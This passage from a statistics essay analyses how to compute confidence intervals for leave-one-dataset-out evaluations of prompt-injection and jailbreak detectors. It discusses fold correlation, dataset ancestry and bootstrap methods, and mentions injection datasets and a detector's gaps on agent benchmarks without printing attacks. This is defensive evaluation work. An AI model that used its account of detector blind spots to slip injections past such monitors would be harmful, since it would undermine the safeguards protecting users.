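When *c* is positive, the scores behave as if each were a sum μ + Z + εᵢ, where Z has variance *c* and is the same for every fold, and the εᵢ are unrelated to each other. Within a single evaluation, Z moves all 17 scores by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Fomin's average of 80.6% could come from a μ of 80 and a Z of 0.6, or from a μ of 75 and a Z of 5.6, with the same 17 scores. The product of scores from two different folds has expectation *c* + μ², so one set of scores provides an estimate of this sum but not of either term separately.

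The variance of an average cannot be negative, so *c* is at least −*s*²/(K − 1), and it is at most *s*². With 17 datasets, these bounds only restrict *c* to between −*s*²/16 and *s*². To do better, an evaluator has to assume something about *c*, train additional models, or choose a target that *c* does not affect.

### Assuming a value for the correlation

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, took the first route. If ρ = *c*/*s*² is the correlation between two scores, the true variance of the average equals the expected sample variance multiplied by

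1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ).

Nadeau and Bengio studied J random splits of the data, each with n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples. They replaced the unknown ρ with the test share n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which turns the multiplier into

1/J + n₂/n₁.

For 17 datasets of equal size, J is 17 and n₂/n₁ is 1/16. The standard error of Fomin's macro-average grows by a factor of √(1 + 17/16), or about 1.44, from 4.0 to 5.7 points. Nadeau and Bengio also replace the multiplier 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation computed from few scores. For 17 scores, the new multiplier is 2.12, and the interval runs from about 68% to 93%, compared with 73% to 88% from the textbook formula.

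This correction is only a heuristic for LODO. To justify their value of ρ, Nadeau and Bengio assumed that a model's loss on an example depends on the size of the training set but not on which examples are in it. Under that assumption, scores from different splits are correlated only because random test sets partly overlap. LODO test sets never overlap, so the assumption implies a correlation of zero. The correlation in LODO comes entirely from the training sets, whose contents the derivation leaves out, so the derivation does not support a value of 1/17.

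The datasets' unequal sizes also make n₂/n₁ ambiguous. Measured in prompts, the ratio is 0.17 when BIPIA is left out and 0.004 when HarmBench is left out. Counting datasets instead gives 1/16 in every fold and fits the macro-average better, but it is still a convention.

The correction worked well in its original setting. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset and ran tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%.

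*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reported less favourable results from a much larger check of intervals computed from fold scores, using 1,833 real datasets. Nominal 95% intervals covered the target only about 55% of the time and were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. For logistic regression, using the t distribution raised coverage from 56% to 72%. Nadeau and Bengio's correction, also with a t distribution, reached about 76%. An evaluator who applies this correction to LODO scores should therefore not expect 95% coverage, even if the datasets were independent draws.

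Adding more random splits does not solve the problem either. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) reports that the corrected intervals became narrower as the number of splits grew to about 50, but for decision trees on samples of 10,000, their coverage also got worse.

### Using groups with no dataset in common

Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem applies to a single set of overlapping folds. If the datasets are independent, two scores that share no dataset in training or testing are also independent, so their expected product is μ² alone. An evaluator needs such pairs of scores to separate μ² from *c*.

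*A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) shows that when each model trains on *g* observations, the smallest sample that allows an unbiased variance estimate is 2*g* + 2, enough for two separate training sets and a test observation for each. This result applies to the average over all possible splits of that size. For models trained on 16 datasets, the evaluator would need 34 datasets. With only 17, each model could train on at most seven, and there are 19,448 ways to choose them. A random selection of those splits would give a good approximation, but the result would describe probes trained on seven datasets, which may well be worse than a probe trained on 17.

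Nadeau and Bengio proposed a cheaper method along the same lines. Applied to LODO, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the datasets at random into two groups of eight, leaving one out.
2. Run LODO separately within each group and compute the two averages.
3. Take half the squared difference between the averages.
4. Repeat with other random divisions and average the results.

Because the two groups are independent, half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a LODO average over eight datasets. The variance for 17 datasets should be smaller, so the method is deliberately conservative. Bates and colleagues consider it much too conservative in most cases, because its models train on less than half the data. Nadeau and Bengio found that five to ten random divisions were enough, which would mean 80 to 160 short training runs for a probe. The interval would probably be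 too wide, but calculating it would not require guessing ρ.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues showed the problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, using a logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be √2.65 (about 1.6) times as wide.

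Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures how far a cross-validated estimate tends to be from the truth by running it on part of the data and checking it on the rest. For each held-out block, the procedure has three steps:

1. Cross-validate within the remaining blocks and record the average error, A.
2. Train one model on all the remaining blocks and record its average error, B, on the held-out block.
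3. Compute (A − B)², and estimate the variance of B from the spread of errors within the held-out block.

B is only a noisy measurement of the model's true error, so (A − B)² is too large on average. Bates and colleagues proved the identity

E[(A − true error)²] = E[(A − B)²] − E[(B − true error)²].

They estimate both terms on the right by averaging over blocks and over many random divisions of the data, which gives an estimate of the squared error of cross-validation for the fitted model. In the 90-example simulation, nested intervals missed 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual intervals. In samples of 50 communities from real crime data, nested intervals reduced the miss rate from 24% to 14% but were 2.8 times as wide.

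Computation is not much of an obstacle to nested cross-validation for LODO. Bates and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as many model fits for nested cross-validation as for ordinary cross-validation, mostly because they used 200 random divisions of the data. LODO has only one division, so it would need the 17 usual models plus 136 that each leave out a pair of datasets. Each pair needs only one model because, for example, the model trained without Enron or Dolly can be used in the inner evaluation for either one.

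The third step is difficult when a held-out block contains one dataset, because the variance of B cannot be estimated from a single score. The variation among prompts within that dataset cannot be used instead, because it measures how precisely B reflects performance on one source, and the true error here is an average over sources. Subtracting only the prompt-level noise would leave the squared error for predicting the score on a single new dataset, which is useful for a prediction interval but much too large for a confidence interval.

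An evaluator could instead hold out three or four datasets at a time. The variance of B would then come from three or four scores, and the difference between two such rough estimates could be negative. To avoid implausible results, Bates and colleagues keep the standard error between the usual value and √K times that value. With five outer blocks, the standard error of Fomin's average could then be anywhere from about 4 to 9 points. Unless the estimate is fairly precise, the result could depend mostly on these limits.

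### Stable training procedures

Bayle and colleagues estimate the average true error of the fitted fold models, so they do not need the missing covariance. If a badly labelled dataset damages 16 of 17 models, both the measured average and the true average performance of those models fall. The difference between the two need not change, so the usual standard error can be correct for this target even when it is too small for the procedure average.

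Their central limit theorem gives the conditions. Let R̂ be the cross-validated error, R the true average error of the fitted models, and σ the standard deviation of the loss on a random example once training sets are averaged out. For *n* independent examples from one distribution,

√*n* (R̂ − R)/σ

approaches a standard normal distribution as *n* grows, provided that the training algorithm is stable enough. Stability here means that replacing one training example has little effect on how the model's losses differ from one test example to another. The average squared effect has to become negligible compared with σ²/*n*. Under slightly stronger conditions, the sample variance of the held-out losses is a consistent estimate of σ², even when the evaluator leaves out one observation at a time.

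In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with 700 to 11,000 training examples, the intervals had close to 95% coverage and were narrower than the alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then made some of the algorithms less stable by weakening the regularization of a neural network and growing deeper trees. Tests comparing two of these algorithms gave too many false positives, but intervals for a single algorithm remained good. The same instability affects single-algorithm intervals less because one algorithm's losses vary more than the difference between two algorithms' losses.

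With datasets as the observations, σ²/*n* is about 269/17, or 16 squared points, in Fomin's benchmark. Replacing one training dataset would therefore typically have to change a held-out score by well under 4 points. Suppose that replacing one closely related dataset changes the score by 20 points and replacing any of the other 15 changes nothing. The average squared effect is then 400/16 = 25, which is too large. Fomin's tests that hold out whole categories of attack make effects of this size plausible. The large variance between datasets makes the condition easier to meet than it would be for a more uniform benchmark, but 17 datasets are also far fewer than the 700 examples in the smallest of these experiments.

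### Two roles for each dataset

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, express the variance in terms of each observation's contribution to the average, which comes through its own held-out score and through the models it helps to train. Their identity for the variance is exact at every sample size. It is the sum of a part due to single observations and parts due to the joint effects of pairs, triples and larger sets. None of these parts can be negative.

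The first part is the easiest to interpret with datasets as the observations. Let Vᵢ be the validation influence of Dᵢ, meaning how far its held-out score is from μ after averaging over possible training sets. Let Tᵢ be its training influence. This is K − 1 times the change in a model's expected score on a new dataset when one of the K − 1 training datasets is known to be Dᵢ. Ignoring joint effects,

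Ȳ − μ ≈ (1/K) Σᵢ (Vᵢ + Tᵢ), and so

Var(Ȳ) ≈ [Var(V) + Var(T) + 2 Cov(V, T)]/K.

The usual estimate captures roughly the Var(V) term and misses the other two. O'Connell and Speiser also give a formula for the covariance between held-out scores. For LODO it becomes

*c* ≈ ((K − 2)/(K − 1)²) Var(T) + (2/(K − 1)) Cov(V, T).

The first term comes from the K − 2 training datasets that two folds share. The second arises because each fold's test set is in the other's training data.

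This formula shows how small an effect is enough to matter. Let δ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one training dataset's effect on expected accuracy. Then Var(T) is (K − 1)²δ², and the first term is simply (K − 2)δ². The following values are for Fomin's 17 scores if V and T are uncorrelated:

| Typical effect of one training dataset (δ) | Covariance *c*, in squared points | Correlation between two folds | Standard error of the average |
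|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0% | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 points | 3.8 | 1.4% | 4.4 points |
| 1 point | 15 | 5.3% | 5.6 points |
| 2 points | 60 | 18% | 8.7 points |

If each training dataset typically changes expected accuracy by one point, the correlation between folds is only about 5%, but the standard error is 40% larger than the usual formula gives. Nadeau and Bengio's correction happens to give almost the same standard error, 5.7 points, but its estimate would be much too small if the typical effect were two points.

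The covariance between V and T could change these numbers considerably. With δ at one point, a correlation of −0.3 between V and T would reduce *c* from 15 to about 5 and give a standard error of 4.6 points, while +0.3 would raise *c* to about 25 and give a standard error of 6.4 points. A negative correlation means that datasets with low held-out scores tend to be especially useful for training, as HarmBench may be.

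Nobody has published an estimate of δ for a safety benchmark. The 136 models that leave out pairs of datasets would give a rough one, because they show how each score changes when one more dataset is missing. The important quantity is the effect on average performance across sources, so δ can be small even when scores on single datasets change by 10 or 20 points, if gains on some sources offset losses on others.

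The identity also clarifies what Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes. O'Connell and Speiser show that, ignoring joint effects, the correction is right for random splits only if Cov(V, T)/Var(T) equals a particular negative value or both terms are zero. That value is −15/32 for splits that train on 16/17 of the data. Putting it into the LODO formula gives *c* = 0, so LODO would not need the correction if the same ratio held there.

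O'Connell and Speiser found that using fewer folds, for example by holding out several datasets at once, doesn't help reduce the variance. Larger test blocks reduce the overlap between training sets, but the total contribution of the training terms stays about the same because each observation still helps to train all the models except one. Leaving out one observation at a time usually gives the smallest variance of any K-fold design.

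The training terms also depend on the metric. They vanish in large samples when the evaluator reports the same smooth loss that training minimizes, because a small change in the fitted model then has almost no effect on that loss. Fomin's logistic regression minimizes a regularized log loss, but the reported metrics are accuracy and AUC, so this argument does not apply. In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser, the training terms made up 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities).

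### Datasets as observations

Some of the identity's assumptions carry over easily to datasets. The training algorithm must treat its observations symmetrically, and logistic regression on pooled prompts does, since the order of the datasets does not affect its result. Datasets can differ in size if size is treated as one of their random properties. The macro-average of accuracy also meets the identity's requirements for a metric, but the pooled AUC does not, because the identity covers only pairs scored by the same model.

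The approximations that ignore joint effects need many observations. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations, variance predictions based only on single-observation effects were off by as much as 23%. Adding the effects of pairs brought the predictions within 6% of the measured variance. With 17 datasets, joint effects could be much larger. For example, if two datasets are similar, removing one from training may change little because the other remains, while removing both may change a great deal.

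A normal approximation also requires that no single observation has much influence on the average. Leaving HarmBench out of Fomin's macro-average raises it from 80.6% to 83.0%, which is more than half the usual standard error, not counting HarmBench's effect on the other models. An interval based on the normal or t distribution is therefore rough at this sample size, even with the right variance.

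The exact identity holds for any number of observations, but only if they are independent draws from one distribution. The methods of Bates, Bayle, Fuchs and their colleagues rely on the same assumption. The equal-covariance calculation also needs it for *c* to be the same for every pair of folds. Safety datasets are not independent draws, because researchers build some of them from others and choose which ones to publish. O'Connell and Speiser leave dependent observations to future work.

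## Why safety datasets are not a random sample of future data

An average over 17 datasets is evidence about an 18th only if the 18th is statistically like the others. It would be if all the datasets were drawn independently from one distribution, or if they met a weaker condition called exchangeability. There are good reasons to doubt that safety datasets meet either condition.

### Exchangeability and independence

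Datasets D₁, …, Dₙ are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution:

(D₁, …, Dₙ) has the same distribution as (D_π(1), …, D_π(n)) for every permutation π.

Datasets are exchangeable if, before looking at their contents, an evaluator has no reason to expect anything different from the first than from the last, or from one pair than from another. These datasets must include the future one, since the evaluator wants to learn about it. Datasets are independent if the contents of some give no information about the contents of the others. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but in general either property can hold without the other.

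Suppose a research group picks one language model at random and has it write ten datasets, using the same instructions each time. The order of the datasets carries no information, so they are exchangeable. They are also dependent because they share the model's typical phrasing, so a detector that does badly on nine of them will probably do badly on the tenth.

Suppose ten groups build one dataset each without contact with one another. The first five collect blunt harmful requests, and the last five collect attacks on AI agents. These datasets are independent but not exchangeable, since swapping the first with the last would change the joint distribution. A classifier's average score on the first five is a poor guide to its score on the sixth.

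Exchangeability is enough to justify statements about ranks. If 18 datasets are exchangeable and the training procedure treats them all alike, the newest dataset has a 1 in 18 chance of having the lowest LODO score, ignoring ties, whatever the distribution of the scores. Exchangeability alone does not justify a standard error that shrinks as datasets accumulate. In the example with one language model, the average over more and more datasets approaches the detector's performance on that model's writing, which may be far from its average performance over all the models the group could have picked.

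David, Fomin and LeVi later added 11 datasets to Fomin's benchmark, and three of these had lower scores than all 17 original datasets. If all 28 datasets were exchangeable, the chance that the three lowest scores all belonged to the later 11 would be (11 × 10 × 9)/(28 × 27 × 26), or about 5%. This is weak evidence against exchangeability, because the pattern was noticed only after the scores were known and the later probes were trained on more datasets. But two of the three datasets consist of harmless requests to use software tools, and none of Fomin's five benign datasets contains anything similar.

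Exchangeability of datasets is also different from exchangeability of prompts. The classifier Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time when it used sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations, so prompts from different datasets are clearly not exchangeable. The datasets themselves could still be exchangeable, because random draws from a varied population of sources would also be easy to tell apart.

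### Datasets with common ancestors

Gandalf and Mosscap, which Fomin merged because they share a system prompt, are the plainest case of common origin in the benchmark.

Other connections between datasets are easier to miss. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, includes 676 attacks from Qualifire, 126 from Deepset and 576 benign prompts from Dolly. Fomin's benchmark also uses all three sources, so adding PIDS-Bench as an 18th dataset would partly mean testing on familiar material. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that some prompts in JailbreakHub are based on prompts like those in the older JailbreakChat.

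Removing repetition within a dataset can introduce repetition across datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in a released set of jailbreaks all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters appended to it. The paper's replacement set has 850 different requests, but 520 come from AdvBench and the other 330 from HEx-PHI, both existing collections.

This kind of reuse is now normal. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety in *SafetyPrompts*. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their data from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were written entirely by language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. This resembles the example of exchangeable but dependent datasets. Another 26 of the 144 were made from templates,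 in which a program fills a few sentence patterns with many different words.

Nobody has a complete record of which safety datasets were derived from which others. *OpenDataArena* (2025) studied a related case, datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It found that many datasets researchers usually treat as independent were derived from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) adds that most of these links are undocumented. An evaluator who checks only the documentation will therefore probably miss some related datasets.

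### Differences in content and selection

Even unrelated datasets may not be exchangeable. Most of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and an evaluator who knows which expects different scores for the two classes, so the scores are exchangeable within each class at best. Real traffic, in contrast, usually mixes attacks and harmless prompts from the same users and in the same formats.

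The datasets also differ in what they label malicious. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed more than 20 public prompt-injection datasets and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. They define an injection as text that overrides an application's or user's instructions. By that definition, making a translation tool write computer code is an attack, but sending a harmful request to a model with no instructions to override is not. Fomin's benchmark gives injections and plain harmful requests the same label. A low score on a held-out dataset can therefore reflect a different definition of malicious rather than a failure to recognize dangerous prompts. Even under one definition, the label can cover both successful and failed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions, one of which produced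 LLMail, achieved their goal.

Unequal dataset sizes can be a problem because size tends to depend on how people made the dataset, rather than varying at random. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, the smallest dataset has 40 prompts and the largest has 21.5 million. Those with up to 1,000 entries tend to be narrow, handwritten tests, while those with at least 100,000 are often broader and come from templates or language models. An average weighted by size therefore mostly describes performance on machine-made text.

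Selection by availability is probably the hardest problem to correct. Damianakis and Psounis kept only openly downloadable datasets under one permissive licence, which left 20. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses public datasets partly to make its results comparable with earlier work, which is sensible but means the same few datasets keep being reused. Much relevant data also stays private. Röttger and colleagues found that 11 of 16 model releases with safety results relied on undisclosed proprietary data.

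The public datasets are also unusual in ways that matter for a detector. Of the 144 in the review, 113 are entirely in English, and very few contain natural conversations between people and language models. Damianakis and Psounis found that attackers in the LLMail competition, who could adapt to the defences, favoured techniques that curated benchmarks contain few examples of.

Survey statisticians deal with a milder version of this problem. Hornung and colleagues discuss samples that do not follow the population's distribution because some members were more likely to be selected. A survey's designers know the selection probabilities and can use them to reweight the answers. Nobody knows the probability that a given kind of attack ends up in a public dataset, and that probability is zero for attacks that have not been invented yet.

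### Relatives in the training data raise the score

If a dataset related to the held-out one stays in the training data and raises the held-out score, the estimate is biased upward. Related datasets also tend to have similar scores, so their average varies more than an average over unrelated ones. A wider interval can account for this added variance, but it does not correct the bias.

Fomin measured the bias by holding out whole categories of data at once:

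| Category | Datasets | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, category held out | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% | −26.5 |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% | −1.0 |
| Indirect injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 62.3% | 61.6% | −0.7 |
| Benign prompts | Five all-benign datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% | −3.7 |

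(The LODO column differs somewhat from averages of Fomin's main results, by about five points for indirect injections.)

The drop on harmful requests cannot be due to having less training data, because AdvBench and HarmBench together have only 920 prompts, less than 1% of the benchmark. The probe apparently learned to recognize one dataset largely from the other, and their prompts lie close together in the language model's activations. By contrast, removing all five benign datasets, which supply nearly three quarters of all benign prompts, lowered the score by less than four points.

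The small change for indirect injections is the net result of larger changes in individual datasets that partly cancel out. Accuracy on LLMail rose, so it must have fallen on BIPIA, InjecAgent or both. Over the whole benchmark, holding out categories reduced accuracy by 2.6 points and pooled AUC by 2.8. The bias was therefore modest on average but very large for one of the four categories.

Searching for exact duplicates would not have revealed this, because AdvBench and HarmBench share none, even though they had by far the largest effect on each other. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, but all of these were benign, such as common instructions and email headers. A prompt that appears in both Dolly and OpenOrca stays in the training data when Dolly is held out, so LODO does not remove this leak, which raises scores on benign datasets. Fomin expects that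 deleting the duplicates would widen the gap between LODO and cross-validation.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows the same problem in a detector already in public use. PIGuard, a small classifier for prompt injections, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign inputs. At the same false positive rate, it caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It contains none of the attack strings used for the 95.1% figure, because BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. But both halves come from the same generator and are planted in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, and scoring PIGuard on both halves raised the figure only to 97.9%.

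The bias can also be small. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, a training set for safety classifiers, both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are truly malicious, fell by only 2 to 3 points. Some of that drop may be because the selected prompts are harder.

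If a related dataset in the training data raises a classifier's score on the held-out dataset, whether that counts as bias depends on the data the classifier will face in use. Hornung and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, that test data resemble the new data the model will be applied to. If more than half of new safety datasets reuse older ones, the next published benchmark will probably also have related datasets in the training data, and ordinary LODO imitates that situation fairly well. A new style of attack on a deployed agent may have no related dataset in the training data. Holding out the whole category imitates that case better, though even that test may be too easy.

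### Which datasets to group

Fomin found that scores varied more within attack categories than between them. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench are in the same category, but the scores were 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench. This is a reason not to treat each category as one group.

For the seven datasets in the three attack categories, a standard analysis-of-variance estimate of the correlation between two scores from the same category is about −0.55. This estimate is extremely uncertain because it is based on only seven scores, but it gives no sign that datasets in the same category have similar scores. AdvBench and HarmBench are therefore closely related as training data but very different as tests. Grouping them would help remove the bias, but counting them as one observation would discard a real difference between them.

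Shared text between training and test data is also an unreliable guide to performance. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of shopping tools, a form of input new to PIGuard, and found that it caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one of the nine others. The best detector on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, made by Horizon-Labs, had trained on structured tool output with planted instructions, though its training data had no detectable overlap with either benchmark. These results suggest grouping datasets by the form of their inputs and the way people generated them, as well as by topic, but the comparison of seen and unseen attacks rests on only one detector.

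In image classification, *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the domains within standard benchmarks cluster strongly, so leaving one out is an easier test than it appears.

Spatial statistics offers a way to handle related datasets without putting them in fixed groups. Hornung and colleagues describe a version of cross-validation that removes all training data within a buffer zone around each test location. For safety datasets, this would mean removing AdvBench from the training data when testing on HarmBench, while still reporting a separate score for each. The buffer should be wide enough to make the test data as unfamiliar to the classifier as the data it will see in use. A buffer that is too wide removes useful training data and makes the classifier look worse than it will be.

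### The effective number of datasets

The added variance can be expressed as a smaller number of datasets. Suppose K scores have the same variance *s*², and let *r* be the average correlation over all pairs. Replacing the covariance *c* in the earlier formula for the variance of an average with *rs*² gives:

Var(Ȳ) = (*s*²/K) × [1 + (K − 1)*r*].

An average of *m* independent scores would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of datasets:

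K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)*r*).

With 17 datasets and *r* = 0.2, this is 17/4.2, or about 4. The table shows other values, along with the standard error of Fomin's macro-average that each would imply:

| Average correlation *r* | Effective number, K = 17 | Effective number, K = 100 | Standard error of Fomin's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 5.5 points |
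| 0.1 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.8 points |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.1 points |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 16.9 points |

For positive *r*, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. If *r* stays at 0.2, collecting 83 more datasets adds less than one effective dataset. Correlated scores also lie closer together, so their spread understates *s*, and the standard error grows faster than the effective number alone suggests.

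Examples within a dataset may not be independent either. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

Copying can reduce the number much further. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,387 injections on web pages but only 363 distinct templates, one of which accounted for 3,504 injections. If a detector classifies every copy of a template the same way, its recall on this collection is no more precise than recall on about 19 independent prompts. The largest template alone sets that limit, since 1/(3,504/15,387)² is about 19. Weighting templates equally would avoid most of this loss of precision, but it would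 measure recall on templates rather than on attacks as they occur.

A few related pairs do not make *r* large. In Fomin's benchmark, five of the 136 pairs of datasets fall within one of the three attack categories. Even if the scores in those five pairs were perfectly correlated and all other pairs were uncorrelated, *r* would be only 0.04, and the 17 datasets would count as about 11. For *r* to reach 0.2, something would have to affect most of the benchmark at once, such as a shared style of research data or the overlap between training sets.

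One set of scores cannot reveal an influence shared by all the datasets in a benchmark. Miller could estimate the correlation within passages because DROP has many passages, but here there is only one benchmark. Running the evaluation on four language models does not add benchmarks, because the datasets are the same each time. Measuring the similarity of the datasets' text or activations cannot replace having more benchmarks, as AdvBench and HarmBench show.

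The estimated correlation within categories also depends on how the datasets are grouped. Adding the five benign datasets as a fourth category changes it from −0.55 to about 0.2, mostly because benign datasets have high scores. An evaluator therefore has little basis for choosing one value of *r*, but can report the average under several plausible values.

The value of *r* also depends on which population the datasets are meant to represent. Suppose every public dataset is in polished English and real traffic is not. If the population includes all real traffic, this shared trait biases the 17 datasets' scores in the same direction, which raises *r*. The trait adds nothing to *r* if the population is only public datasets, because it doesn't vary among them.

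### Whether hand-picked datasets can count as a sample

Statisticians can treat the datasets as fixed or as random. If the datasets are fixed, the analysis concerns only these 17, so the target is the fold average and the only uncertainty comes from finite test sets. The argument for this view is that no one drew the datasets at random from a larger population. A standard error that assumes such a population may look like a measurement even though it depends on an invented assumption.

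Few evaluators are interested only in those 17 datasets. They use LODO to argue that a classifier will work on unfamiliar data, and a fixed-view interval, such as Fomin's for the pooled AUC, does not measure uncertainty about performance on such data.

On the random view, the evaluator treats the datasets as draws from a population. Miller does this explicitly for test questions, supposing that they come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption lets an evaluator estimate an underlying skill instead of a score on one particular list of questions. It is more plausible for questions that one team wrote by one method than for datasets that many teams built for different purposes and an evaluator then selected. When questions come in groups, Miller also assumes that the groups are independent draws, but shared ancestry undermines that assumption for safety datasets.

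The random view is more useful for claims about new data, provided that the evaluator names a specific population, such as "English-language prompt-attack datasets that researchers will publish next year." Others can dispute a claim about that population and test it on later datasets. "Future attacks" is too vague, because no one can say how the existing datasets represent them. A random-view interval also omits selection bias, so it is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty about real traffic. The fixed-view average and the individual scores are still worth reporting beside it because they don't depend on the choice of population.

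An evaluator could also make the random view partly true by sampling from the public catalogue of safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues maintain. The evaluator would group the entries by ancestry, draw groups at random and run LODO on the datasets drawn. Random selection would then justify inference about the rest of the catalogue without an imaginary population. That inference would not extend to private data or to attacks that appear later, and few evaluators would want to leave out well-known benchmarks that were not drawn.

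## Resampling whole datasets with the block bootstrap

An evaluator who treats the datasets as draws from a named population still needs an interval for average performance on that population. When no formula is available, the usual tool is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as the population. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out, and then recomputes the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of the recomputed values estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

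Drawing single items works only if they are independent. Künsch (1989) studied time series, where today's value resembles yesterday's, and drew blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the dependence within each block. In clustered data, the clusters can serve as the blocks. Field and Welsh (2007) found that whether a bootstrap for clustered data estimates the variance correctly depends on the model assumed for the clusters. Drawing whole clusters works under a random-effects model such as Yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ if there are many clusters. In a safety benchmark, the clusters are datasets, and there are few of them.

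### Four ways to resample

The simplest method resamples examples within datasets:

1. From each dataset Dᵢ, draw nᵢ stored predictions with replacement.
2. Compute the accuracy on each dataset, then the macro-average.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.

This captures only test-set noise, so it gives an interval for the fold average. For Fomin's 17 accuracies, the standard error is 0.24 points and the interval runs from 80.1% to 81.0%.

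The block bootstrap over datasets keeps each dataset's predictions together:

1. Draw K datasets with replacement from the K available.
2. Average their held-out scores, counting a dataset twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.

The standard error rises to 3.9 points, and the interval widens to about 73% to 88%. This method captures variation between datasets. It also captures test-set noise, because each stored score already contains some of it.

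A third method resamples at both levels:

1. Draw K datasets with replacement.
2. Within each drawn dataset, draw its predictions with replacement.
3. Compute the macro-average and repeat.

This counts test-set noise twice, once in the stored scores and again in the new draws. The double counting is negligible for Fomin's large test sets, but it would make the standard error about 9% too large if each dataset had only 20 prompts.

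These three methods all use predictions from the original 17 models. They cannot recover the covariance between folds, because resampling stored scores never changes a training set. The fourth method retrains the models:

1. Draw K datasets with replacement.
2. Run the whole LODO procedure on them, training every fold from scratch.
3. Record the macro-average and repeat.

In principle, this also captures variation due to the training datasets, and to random seeds if each run uses a new one. However, it does not work as written.

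### Copies in both training and test data

If a resample contains Mosscap twice, LODO holds out one copy and trains on the other, so the model has already seen every test prompt. This happens often. With 17 draws, the chance that a held-out dataset has at least one more copy in the resample is

1 − (16/17)¹⁶ ≈ 62%.

Fomin's probe averaged 94.5% on new prompts from the six sources with official test sets when it had also been trained on those sources. If the 62% of folds with a leak also averaged 94.5% and the rest averaged 80.6%, the bootstrap averages would centre on about 89%. The resulting interval would measure something close to ordinary cross-validation performance.

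Clinical researchers face the same problem with repeated measurements. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, note that leaving out one observation gives optimistic results when others from the same patient remain in training. They recommend validation that resamples patients instead of observations. For LODO that is not quite enough, since the copies of a dataset also have to stay together after the resampling:

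1. Draw K datasets with replacement and let mᵢ be the number of times Dᵢ was drawn.
2. For each distinct dataset in the draw, remove all its copies and train on the rest, giving Dⱼ weight mⱼ.
3. Score the model on Dᵢ and give that score weight mᵢ/K in the average.
4. Repeat, and use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

Datasets with a known common origin, such as Gandalf and Mosscap, should count as copies of each other here.

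The corrected version trains each model on about 10 different datasets instead of 16, because a resample of 17 contains only about 11 distinct datasets. This probably makes the averages too low, so the last step uses their standard deviation instead of their percentiles. The standard deviation may also be too large, since one dataset probably matters more when there are fewer others. The amount of computation is moderate, with about 500 resamples requiring some 5,500 training runs that each take minutes for a logistic regression.

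The jackknife avoids copies altogether by leaving out datasets instead of redrawing them. The evaluator removes Dⱼ from the benchmark, runs LODO on the other K − 1 datasets, and calls the average A₋ⱼ. After doing this for every dataset, the standard error is

SE = √[((K − 1)/K) Σⱼ(A₋ⱼ − Ā)²],

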